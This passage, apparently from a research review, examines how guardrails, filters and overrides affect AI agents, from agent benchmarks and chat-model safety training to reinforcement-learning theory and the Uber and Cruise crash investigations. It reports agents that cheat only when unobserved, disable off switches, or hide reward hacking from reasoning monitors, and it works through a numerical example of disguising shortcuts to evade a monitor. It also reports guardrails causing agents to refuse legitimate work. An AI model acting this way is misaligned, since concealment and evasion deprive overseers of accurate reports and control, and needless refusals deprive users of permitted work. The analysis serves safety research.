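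With the rules, the share of runs with improper behaviour fell from 69% to 27%, and the share in which the agent completed the whole task properly rose from 22% to 35%. But the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19% of runs, which it never did without the rules. The reviewers classified the effect of the rules on each of the 300 runs.

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
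| Safer, but some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, with no gain in safety | 25 |
| New safety failure | 6 |
| New safety failure and legitimate work lost | 1 |

There were 129 safety gains and 32 wholly adverse effects, including 7 new safety failures. The agent's behaviour varies between attempts at the same task, so some of those seven failures might have happened without the rules. Some of the gains might have too, but chance alone is unlikely to produce so many more gains than failures. The agent behaved improperly only without the rules on 41 tasks, and only with them on 3.

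In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own organization's guardrail, which intercepts tool calls. They gave agents built on four commercial models 400 situations that called for a tool, some of them unsafe. Without a guardrail, 10.6% of runs included an unsafe call. Checking each call before it ran reduced this to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise a blocked plan reduced it to 7.1%, though the extra gain from revision could be due to chance.

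The agents completed about 70% to 71% of their tasks whether or not the guardrail was on. A figure caption in the paper gives 34% to 38% without explaining the discrepancy, but neither range shows a clear loss in task completion. In 31 attempts to revise a blocked plan, no agent switched to a different unsafe call, though with so few attempts the true rate of switching could still be nearly 10%.

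With one version of the guardrail, which checked only the agent's written replies, unsafe calls involving financial transactions rose from 4.5% to 6.5% of runs. The guardrail may have caused the increase, but the difference is about six runs in 320, so it may also be chance.

The results were quite different when the product dealt with written answers. Verma and colleagues compared three ways of replacing 426 answers that had scored poorly on their scale of responsible behaviour.

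| Method | Answers that then passed | Usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the answer and ask again | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| A separate safety-trained model rewrites it | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| The original model revises it, using feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |

The separate model's rewriting cut the answers' average usefulness by 22%, from 4.70. As with the robot at the kerb, the result depends heavily on what chooses the substitute. When the original model revised its own answers, they stayed useful, but far fewer passed. However, the product's own evaluator decided which answers passed, and the separate model was instructed to satisfy every criterion on the evaluator's scale. Some of its higher pass rate may therefore reflect better compliance with the scale rather than better behaviour.

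### From refusing requests to making answers safe

Developers have usually trained chat assistants to judge the request and then either answer it fully or refuse. This works badly for *dual-use* requests, which may have a harmless or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The user may be planning a display or building a bomb.

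OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a question that read like a technical exercise, but refused a more suspiciously worded question that asked for the same information. A refuse-or-comply rule allows only a full answer or a refusal, so a small change in wording can switch the model's response from one to the other.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Training rewards the answer itself, according to the formula

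reward = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a complete set of dangerous instructions has h = 1 and s = 0, a curt refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe alternative has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to look for the safe alternative. The training changes both whether the model takes the forbidden action and what it does instead.

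In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The models answered each of about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations four times, and an AI model graded the answers.

In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for harmless and malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, which the researchers think involved mostly less serious harm. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three types of request, by 9 percentage points for dual-use requests and 10 for malicious ones.

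Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Safe answers, old training | Safe answers, new training | Old more helpful | New more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

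The AI grader's helpfulness scores are less convincing on malicious requests, where the new training raised them by more than a point on a four-point scale. A plain refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so adding any safety advice raises the score, even if the user has no interest in it. The human results do not depend on the scale, and they support training a model to find a good substitute. But both versions had safety training, so the results do not show how either kind compares with no safety training.

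The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. It blamed the new method for the difference, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The gap of 11 could be chance, and the models differ in much more than their safety training. OpenAI had also found weaknesses, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

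*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about one of the substitutes that OpenAI's method teaches, the general answer that leaves out practical details. It tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, on 115 tasks, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version. On the dual-use versions, an AI grader judged 58% of the general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct ones. A general answer can still reveal a weak point or a strategy. When models turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that, only 19% of their answers were unsafe.

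The models chose how to answer, so they may have given general answers to the more dangerous requests, which could explain part of the difference. Uppaal and colleagues also found that wording still matters a great deal. They phrased each dual-use request in five ways, and in a quarter of cases a model answered some versions safely and others unsafely.

### Net harm, isolated harm or lost usefulness

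Three of the agent studies, by Sun and colleagues, Dai and Wang, and Verma and colleagues, measured dangerous or improper behaviour with and without a guardrail or safety rules. Such behaviour fell overall in all three, so they do not support the idea that these blocks usually do net harm. There is some evidence of isolated harm, mainly the seven new safety failures that Dai and Wang recorded. The evidence for lost usefulness is much stronger. The loss was severe when a guardrail refused whole tasks or withheld approval from authorized calls, and hard to detect when an agent could revise a single call.

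Whether the rules are worth using depends on how often danger arises. Every task in Dai and Wang's test contained a trap. Their rules made 43% of runs safer but lost some legitimate work in 18%. If only one task in a hundred contained a trap, and the rules still lost legitimate work in 18% of all tasks, they would prevent one failure for about every 43 tasks in which they lost work. That would be worthwhile if the failure were a deleted customer database, but not if it were an untidy edit. The 18% figure is probably too high for tasks without traps, since the traps must have set off many of the refusals, but a test made up entirely of traps can't show how much too high.

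Blocking an action can cause harm as well as make an agent less useful. If an agent cancels a customer's old insurance and a guardrail then blocks it from buying the new policy, the customer is left uninsured. Most of these benchmarks would record an incomplete task, the same result as if the agent had done nothing. For tasks like this, a guardrail that checks the whole plan before the first step is safer than one that checks each call as the agent makes it.

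Some agents respond to a restriction by looking for another way to get the same result. The argument about the nearest unblocked strategy predicts this, and Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) observed it in two older open models in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. A successful block can also hide how often an agent tries to break a rule. In one group of their tests, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden bank transfer in 82% of cases while a block was in place. A developer who counted only completed transfers would have seen no violations and had no warning of what might happen if the block failed.

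## Retraining with the block in place

Retraining can adapt a policy to its block, and in the drone experiments it recovered much of the lost performance. But a retrained policy may instead ignore the block or learn to get around it. The outcome depends on how the training algorithm treats overridden actions and how accurately the block identifies the harm.

### What algorithms learn from an override

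Langlois and Everitt call their model a *modified-action Markov decision process*. In it, the executed action can depend on the agent's whole policy, not only on the action it currently proposes, so the model can represent a supervisor who tests an agent in a simulator before letting it act. The model generalizes earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one. Their paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), showed that such interruptions don't affect what Q-learning learns but do affect what a related algorithm, Sarsa, learns.

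The usual reinforcement learning objectives all lead to equally good policies when no actions are blocked, but they can lead to different ones when some are. For example, the delivery robot must choose between an unmarked crossing and a signalled one. It loses 2 points driving to the kerb at the unmarked crossing and gains 8 for crossing there. The signalled route is worth 3. Suppose a human supervisor stops the robot at the kerb nearly every time, and it loses 20 points each time while it waits for staff.

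Q-learning updates its estimate for the action the robot *executed*. When the supervisor stops the robot, the algorithm lowers its estimate for stopping, not for crossing. Its estimate for crossing comes from the few times the supervisor was too slow, so it stays at 8. The algorithm also calculates each estimate as if the robot will be free to take the best action at the next step. Its estimate for driving to the kerb is therefore 6, and the robot keeps driving there and being stopped.

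One version of Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa, uses the action that was actually executed next. It learns that driving to the kerb usually ends in a long wait, so the robot takes the signalled route. If the robot reached the kerb anyway, it would still propose to cross, because Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not for an override of the current action. In some problems, Empirical Sarsa has no stable solution.

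Other algorithms maximize reward directly. *Evolution strategies*, for example, try many variations of a policy and move towards those with the highest total reward. That total includes the effect of every override, so the robot again learns to use the signalled crossing.

The proof that a block does not affect what Q-learning learns assumes that the agent executes every action in every state repeatedly during training. Strict blocks violate this condition. If a filter never lets the robot cross, the algorithm never updates its estimate of the value of crossing. In the simplest version, the estimate keeps its starting value, so the robot proposes the crossing forever if that value is high and gives up if it is low. The result therefore applies best when a supervisor sometimes fails to block the action.

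Developers can make Q-learning adapt to the block by recording the action the agent proposed instead of the one it executed. Q-learning then treats being stopped as a consequence of proposing to cross. This works only when the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it doesn't work if a supervisor decides whether to intervene based on the agent's behaviour in other states.

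### Adapting to the supervisor

The delivery robot's designers want it to adapt to the block, but Langlois and Everitt also built a small experiment in which adapting is undesirable. An agent could do a task in a simulator or for real, and the real task earned more reward. In both settings it could work honestly or gain one extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulator and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw there.

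The table includes Virtual Sarsa, a version that uses the action the policy would propose next, even if the supervisor would block it. The reward is for the setting each agent preferred.

| Algorithm | Preferred setting | Behaviour in the simulator | Behaviour in the real task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, supervisor aborts | −3 |
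| Empirical Sarsa | Simulator | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

An agent that did the real task honestly and behaved honestly in the simulator would have earned 2. None of the algorithms learned to do this, and each produced the same policy in all 100 training runs.

Evolution strategies adapted most fully to the block and gave the designers the worst result. The agent passed up a point in the simulator, which got it past the supervisor, and then cheated outside the simulator. The algorithm kept the variations that scored best, and these behaved well only when tested, though nothing in the algorithm referred to deception. The problem had only three states, so the result shows which policy scores highest, but not how easily training would find such a policy in a large system.

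The agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least and finished nothing. Langlois and Everitt still argue that these agents are preferable, because their attempts to cheat are obvious to the supervisor, who can then correct the reward. If nobody reviews the overrides, this advantage is lost, and the developers have only an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions, with all the drawbacks of a badly matched filter.

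Empirical Sarsa avoided the override differently, by choosing the setting with no supervisor. The same mechanism sent the delivery robot to the signalled crossing. Training teaches an agent to avoid places where overrides reduce its reward, whether those places are dangerous or merely well supervised.

Two further tests used simple grid worlds. In the first, a supervisor could halt the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. The agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while those trained with the other two algorithms moved to disable it. In the second, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made most of the agent's later moves random. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores impairment of the agent's control over its moves, unless the developers decide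 separately for each kind of interference whether to record the proposed or the executed action.

Much current training, including that of many language models, makes a proposal more likely if a high reward follows it. It credits the proposal with everything that happens afterwards, including any override, so it should adapt to blocks too. Langlois and Everitt cite experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent even learned to attack the block itself, producing inputs that defeated a learned filter.

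### When different proposals have the same result

Even when an algorithm takes a filter into account, the filter may leave it with too little information to learn from. Suppose a filter caps a robot's speed at 4 km/h, the best speed on a crowded pavement is 3 km/h, and the reward for driving at speed v is −(v − 3)². If the robot proposes 10 km/h, it drives at 4 and receives −1. If it proposes 9 or 11, it gets the same speed and reward, so it can't learn from these attempts that a lower proposal would be better.

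*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. It analyses filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Such a filter executes the same action for every unsafe proposal that lies straight out from a given point on the edge of the safe set, so those proposals all have the same reward and next state. This helps to explain how a filtered drone could learn extreme commands that made it fly badly once the filter was removed.

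The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes that the learning algorithm converges. Aliasing does not contradict the theorem, but it is one reason a practical algorithm may fail to converge. An action mask avoids aliasing because the agent cannot propose a forbidden action.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including a filter in training. Both use a *critic*, a network that estimates the long-run value of an action, and adjust the policy to raise that estimate.

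If developers treat the filter as *part of the environment*, the critic estimates the value of each proposal and has to learn the filter's effect from experience. A perfect critic would give every proposal above 4 km/h the same value, so the algorithm would have no gradient to follow in that range. Real critics make errors, so their estimates usually vary slightly with the proposed speed, and the policy may still change.

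If developers treat the filter as part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions. To update the policy, the algorithm multiplies the slope of the critic's estimate by how much the executed speed would change if the proposal changed. At 4 km/h the slope is −2, which correctly indicates that driving more slowly would be better. But lowering the proposal from 10 to 9.9 does not change the executed speed, so the algorithm multiplies −2 by 0 and the policy does not change, however accurate the critic is.

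The researchers prove that both designs have the same best achievable performance. The two designs also produce identical updates at every step for algorithms that choose actions at random from a learned distribution and use a critic that values states instead of actions. The updates differ for algorithms that always propose the same action in the same state.

Markgraf and colleagues tested one algorithm of that second type on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each setting. Treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better than putting it inside the policy for stabilizing a drone, managing a building's energy use and steering round obstacles. The two designs were nearly equal for balancing a pendulum. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

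### Penalties for triggering the filter

The usual remedy for aliasing is a penalty on corrections, as in the drone experiments. A common form is

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, the robot loses 36 points for proposing 10 km/h when the limit is 4 km/h, and 25 points for proposing 9 km/h. Because the penalties now differ, the robot learns to propose lower speeds.

Developers can subtract this penalty from the reward or apply it directly to the policy's current proposal. The direct penalty falls to zero at the limit, so it can bring the proposal down to 4 but doesn't push it on to 3. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that estimates all the future penalties an action will lead to. This can move the policy away from the edge of the safe set before the filter has to act.

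With the filter inside the policy, at least one of these two remedies always matched or beat the environment design with a penalty in its reward, but the remedies took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The second critic did better on three tasks, while the direct penalty did better at steering round obstacles, where the shortest safe path runs close to the danger and the best action is often at the edge.

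A penalty also changes the agent's objective, which can worsen its performance. With the algorithm that chose actions at random, every remedy slightly worsened performance on the steering task. Large penalties made the pendulum agent much worse when the filter was part of the environment. The main comparisons use the best of four penalty sizes for each method, so a developer who has to guess the size may gain less.

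These penalties teach an agent not to trigger its filter. In these tasks, the filter triggers only when a proposed action is outside a calculated safe set, so the agent can avoid triggering it only by proposing a safe action. If the filter were instead a detector that relied on the usual signs of harm, the agent could learn to avoid those signs while still proposing harmful actions.

### The penalty that reached a model's reasoning

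Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, which is earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor in OpenAI research from 2025 caught 60% of one kind of cheating when it had access only to a model's actions, and 95% when it also had access to the reasoning.

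*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run that damaged this source of information. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model was not taking fewer shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which adds that features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. The number it mentioned at all fell only from about 89 to 80, so much of the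 61% drop must have come from the model saying less about each one. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is not evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since ordinary training can also reinforce a shortcut that earns reward. The run was small, and no production model came out of it.

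In the OpenAI research, penalizing the model's reasoning made cheating less common but did not stop it. The model no longer mentioned the cheating, which made the remaining cases harder to find.

Some developers try to avoid this by rewarding only what a model does. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, describes training against covert misbehaviour in which the reinforcement learning step rewards the model based only on its actions. This is meant to avoid teaching the model to trick whatever grades its reasoning. The speaker acknowledges that an earlier step, in which the model learns from written examples, puts some pressure on the reasoning.

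Google's penalty did not stop any action from taking effect, so it was not a block. But a monitor that reads the reasoning and vetoes suspicious actions would create the same pressure if developers retrained the model with the monitor in place. Vetoed attempts would receive less reward, so training would favour attempts whose reasoning did not trigger a veto.

### Learning the rule or learning the detector

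These results suggest that if a block stops an action exactly when it is harmful, an agent can avoid the block only by avoiding the harm. But if the block relies on an imperfect detector, the agent can also avoid it by doing the harm in a way the detector misses.

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent earns 2 points for honest work and 3 for a shortcut. If it disguises the shortcut, the extra effort reduces the reward to 2.8. A monitor catches 90% of plain shortcuts and 20% of disguised ones, and the agent earns nothing when caught.

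| Strategy | Reward if not caught | Chance of being caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Plain shortcut | 3 | 90% | 0.3 |
| Disguised shortcut | 2.8 | 20% | 2.24 |

The agent learned to take undisguised shortcuts before there was a monitor. If the developers add the monitor without retraining the agent, 10% of the shortcuts get through. If they retrain the agent with the monitor in place, it learns to disguise the shortcuts and 80% get through. Retraining also raises the agent's own reward from 0.3 to 2.24, so by that measure it repairs the damage done by the block.

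A monitor doesn't have to be perfect to prevent this. Honest work would score higher if the monitor caught more than 29% of disguised shortcuts, or if the agent lost more than 1.2 points when caught. The relevant accuracy is therefore the one against the best disguise that training can find. Developers usually measure accuracy on the behaviour they already have, which here gives a reassuring 90%.

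So exact and imperfect blocks differ partly in degree, and training against an imperfect detector sometimes works well. OpenAI's training for safe answers relied on an AI model's judgments, yet human reviewers also found the new answers safer. In that case, a safe answer was probably easier for the model to produce than an unsafe one that looked safe.

An exact rule guarantees only what it covers. In GrammarRL, the mask enforced its format perfectly, but a small model trained with one reward learned to leave fields empty, which the format always allowed. A rule can also be exact in a filter's model but wrong in the real world. The delivery drones satisfied their separation rule and still had just as many near-collisions. The supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's experiment detected every case of cheating in the simulator, but the harm was cheating in the real task.

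Language models can learn a similar difference between settings. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models trained on harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. The models learned to respond to a prompt's style rather than its harmfulness, behaving safely when it resembled a test and unsafely when it resembled real use. OpenAI has published an example of reasoning in which a model considers breaking an instruction not to write code, then decides to obey because people could see the code being executed. The decision was right, but that reason would not apply if the model expected nobody to look.

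Misleading reasoning can also develop without any detector of cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks with exploitable flaws. In some runs they added a *KL penalty*, a common method that penalizes a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Models trained with it learned to cheat while their reasoning described an attempt to solve the task properly. One plausible explanation is that honest-sounding reasoning stayed closer to what the original model would have written. If so, keeping monitors out of training removes only one source of concealment.

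Developers with an imperfect detector therefore face a trade-off. If they leave the detector out of training, it remains informative, but the policy is poorly prepared for having its actions blocked. Retraining against the detector makes the policy work more smoothly with the block, but the detector may then stop catching the behaviour it was built to detect.

Developers can sometimes prepare a policy for interventions without exposing it to the detector. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, more varied demonstrations prepared robot arms in this way. Developers could also override an agent's actions at random during training, which would give it practice in recovering without revealing what the detector looks for. Neither approach would teach the delivery robot to avoid the kerb, because to do so it has to learn which action the block forbids. Teaching a policy which action is forbidden carries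 little risk when that action is as easy to define as an unmarked crossing.

Developers can use a second detector, kept out of training, to check whether the first one still works. They can no longer rely on it for this if they train several versions of a model and release the one that triggers it least, because this also favours versions it fails to catch.

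## Accident reports and policy studies

Nobody can rerun events on public roads or in public policy with and without a block, so investigators have reconstructed individual crashes in detail, and economists have compared places that adopted a rule with places that did not.

### The braking limits on Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, while an employee supervised from the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs it from the car's records.

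Uber had restricted how its software could brake. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), or braking that built up faster than a set rate. Special rules then applied:

- For one second, the software suppressed braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator.
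- If the hazard remained after that second and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed.
- If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

A hazard that already required braking harder than 0.71 g would usually require even harder braking a second later. Unless the hazard moved away during the delay, the car would therefore probably slow only gradually for a severe hazard, even though the software could brake firmly for a moderate one.

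Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could have made the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. This is a real danger. After an investigation into hard braking, Cruise, another self-driving car company, filed a *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* warning that unexpected braking may cause a driver following closely to hit the car from behind.

The table shows the last seconds before the Tempe crash. The car was already slowing a little for a planned right turn.

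| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 45 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software plans to steer round an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software predicts a collision and begins to suppress braking |
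| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |

The braking rules were only the last of several faults. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If it had predicted her path correctly four or five seconds earlier, gentle braking would have been enough, and the emergency rules would never have applied.

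The recorded speeds can be used to estimate how much the rules worsened the crash. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have taken roughly 0.85 g, which was above the software's limit of 0.71 g but below the 0.92 g that police found the car could reach on that road. If the brakes had acted instantly at full force, the car would have stopped just short of the woman. At a constant 0.71 g, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39 mph.

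Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped much less, because Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would still have applied. The car would have been travelling at more than 30 mph when it reached her. These estimates ignore brake response time and the chance that a slower car would have given her time to walk clear. They suggest that the restrictions reinforced one another, so relaxing only one would have left most of the danger in place.

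### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

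Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates what the system would have achieved. The system would also have had to brake from about 43 mph, the highest speed at which it could respond to pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, also tested this physically by repeating the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

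The Tempe crash is therefore evidence both against and for blocking an AI's actions. Uber's software blocked hard braking, which made the crash worse. But Uber had also removed Volvo's system, an override that could have corrected the software's mistake, so the crash does not show that overrides in general are dangerous.

Uber fixed the incompatibility before it resumed testing in December 2018, by changing its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also gradually removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and made the software keep a record of an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. In robotics terms, Uber re-optimized the rest of the system to suit the override.

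### What the Board held responsible

The NTSB determines a *probable cause* but does not assign legal blame. It found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The Board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

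The braking rules appear in the Board's findings but not in its statement of probable cause. The Board concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads, and that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection. It accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, because a system under development will raise false alarms.

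The operator was, in effect, the substitute for the braking that Uber had blocked, so the design's safety depended on that person's attention. Uber had earlier reduced the operators per car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of what they did. This operator spent 34% of her driving time looking down towards the phone. The Board estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

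The danger came from combining the braking rules with the staffing decision. An engineer reviewing only the braking rules might have found them acceptable because they handed the most difficult cases to a trained human, while a manager reviewing only the staffing might have thought one operator was enough because the software did the driving.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

In the second case, the harm came from a substitute action. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing a junction in San Francisco. In the next lane, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked too late, ran over her at about 18 mph and stopped. A fraction of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

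Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the taxi was programmed either to pull out of traffic or to stay still after a crash, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have stayed still.

The engineering firm Exponent traced the cause of the error, and Cruise (2024) made its analysis public. Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, which detected only one raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software classified the crash as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was wrong on its map, so the software searched for a stopping place further on.

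Another automatic rule limited the harm. As the trapped woman resisted the car's motion, a wheel slipped and its rotation no longer matched the others. The software treated the mismatch as a mechanical fault and stopped the car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent review by a safety engineer, reports that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. One override thus caused an injury and another limited it, although neither was triggered by detecting a person under the car.

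Engineers call such a stopped position a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, not the safest available action. He suggests that public criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved them out of the way quickly. Stopping can also do harm, as it did on Pittsburgh's curb ramps, so a fallback needs reliable information about the car's surroundings. That information is most likely to be wrong in a collision.

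Koopman recommends that a car wait for human help after hitting something it cannot identify. In this case, remote staff had a video connection within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again after less than a tenth of a second. Waiting has a drawback if the car is blocking an ambulance, but a few seconds' delay would have mattered very little here. Cruise eventually made a simpler repair, changing the software so that the car would have stayed still in these circumstances.

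### Automatic braking for human drivers

Automatic emergency braking also adds an override to a finished policy, in this case a human driver's. If the sensors predict a collision and the driver does not react, the car brakes. Millions of cars have it, so researchers can estimate its effect on crash rates.

The largest study comes from a partnership between carmakers and the US government that the research organization MITRE operates. *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (MITRE, 2025) reports that the study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes. The study found that cars with automatic braking ran into the back of other vehicles 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

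Some of that benefit comes from the warning that usually precedes the braking. In an earlier study by the same partnership, reported by Autoblog (2022), cars with only a warning had 16% fewer rear-end crashes, and cars with both a warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer. For every 100 crashes without either system, there would be 84 with a warning and 51 with both. The braking override therefore appears to prevent about 39% of the crashes that still happen with only a warning, if the two groups of cars and drivers are otherwise similar.

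WardsAuto, a trade publication, notes that researchers still had to establish whether the systems had activated in the crashes they studied. The study therefore measures the effect of having the equipment, not of each intervention. The earlier figure counts crashes in which the approaching car had automatic braking, so it would miss a crash in which such a car braked for no reason and the driver behind hit it.

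Even so, a reduction of about half is strong evidence that an override can work well on a policy that was never retrained for it. Several features make this case favourable. The system acts only when a crash seems close, so it leaves nearly all of the driver's choices alone. Braking is usually the right response when a car is about to hit the one in front, and it leaves the driver in a slow or stationary car, which is easy to recover from. An experienced driver has also braked hard before, whereas the filtered robot arms ended up in positions their training had barely covered.

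People can also adapt to an override without being retrained, sometimes for the worse. A driver who trusts automatic braking may pay less attention to the road, as the Uber operator did with a far more capable system. The crash statistics come from ordinary driving, so they include any such effect. If drivers do become more careless, the resulting harm is smaller than the benefit of the braking.

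The results for pedestrians are much weaker. Cars with pedestrian detection had 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. This figure is more relevant to Tempe, and it is far lower than the simulation's result of avoiding the pedestrian in 17 cases out of 20. The simulation covered one situation with perfect sensors, while the 9% includes bad weather, many older systems and people who step out from behind parked cars. An override that works well for one kind of hazard may do little for another, even when the substitute action is the same.

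### What one accident can establish

A good reconstruction can establish a mechanism from a single accident. The Tempe records show when the software predicted a collision, which rule then suppressed braking and how fast the car was going at each moment. Investigators could therefore identify the rule's effect without a second crash. The Cruise analysis similarly shows how a wrong guess about the point of impact caused a precaution to injure someone. Both cases show that a safety rule can cause harm even though its purpose is to prevent it.

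A single accident is weak evidence about a rate. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. If one event in five million miles were the only evidence, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about one per million miles to one per 200 million. Cruise used driving data and simulations to estimate that its software fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. This range is narrower but still spans a factor of ten, and it comes from the company whose product was at fault.

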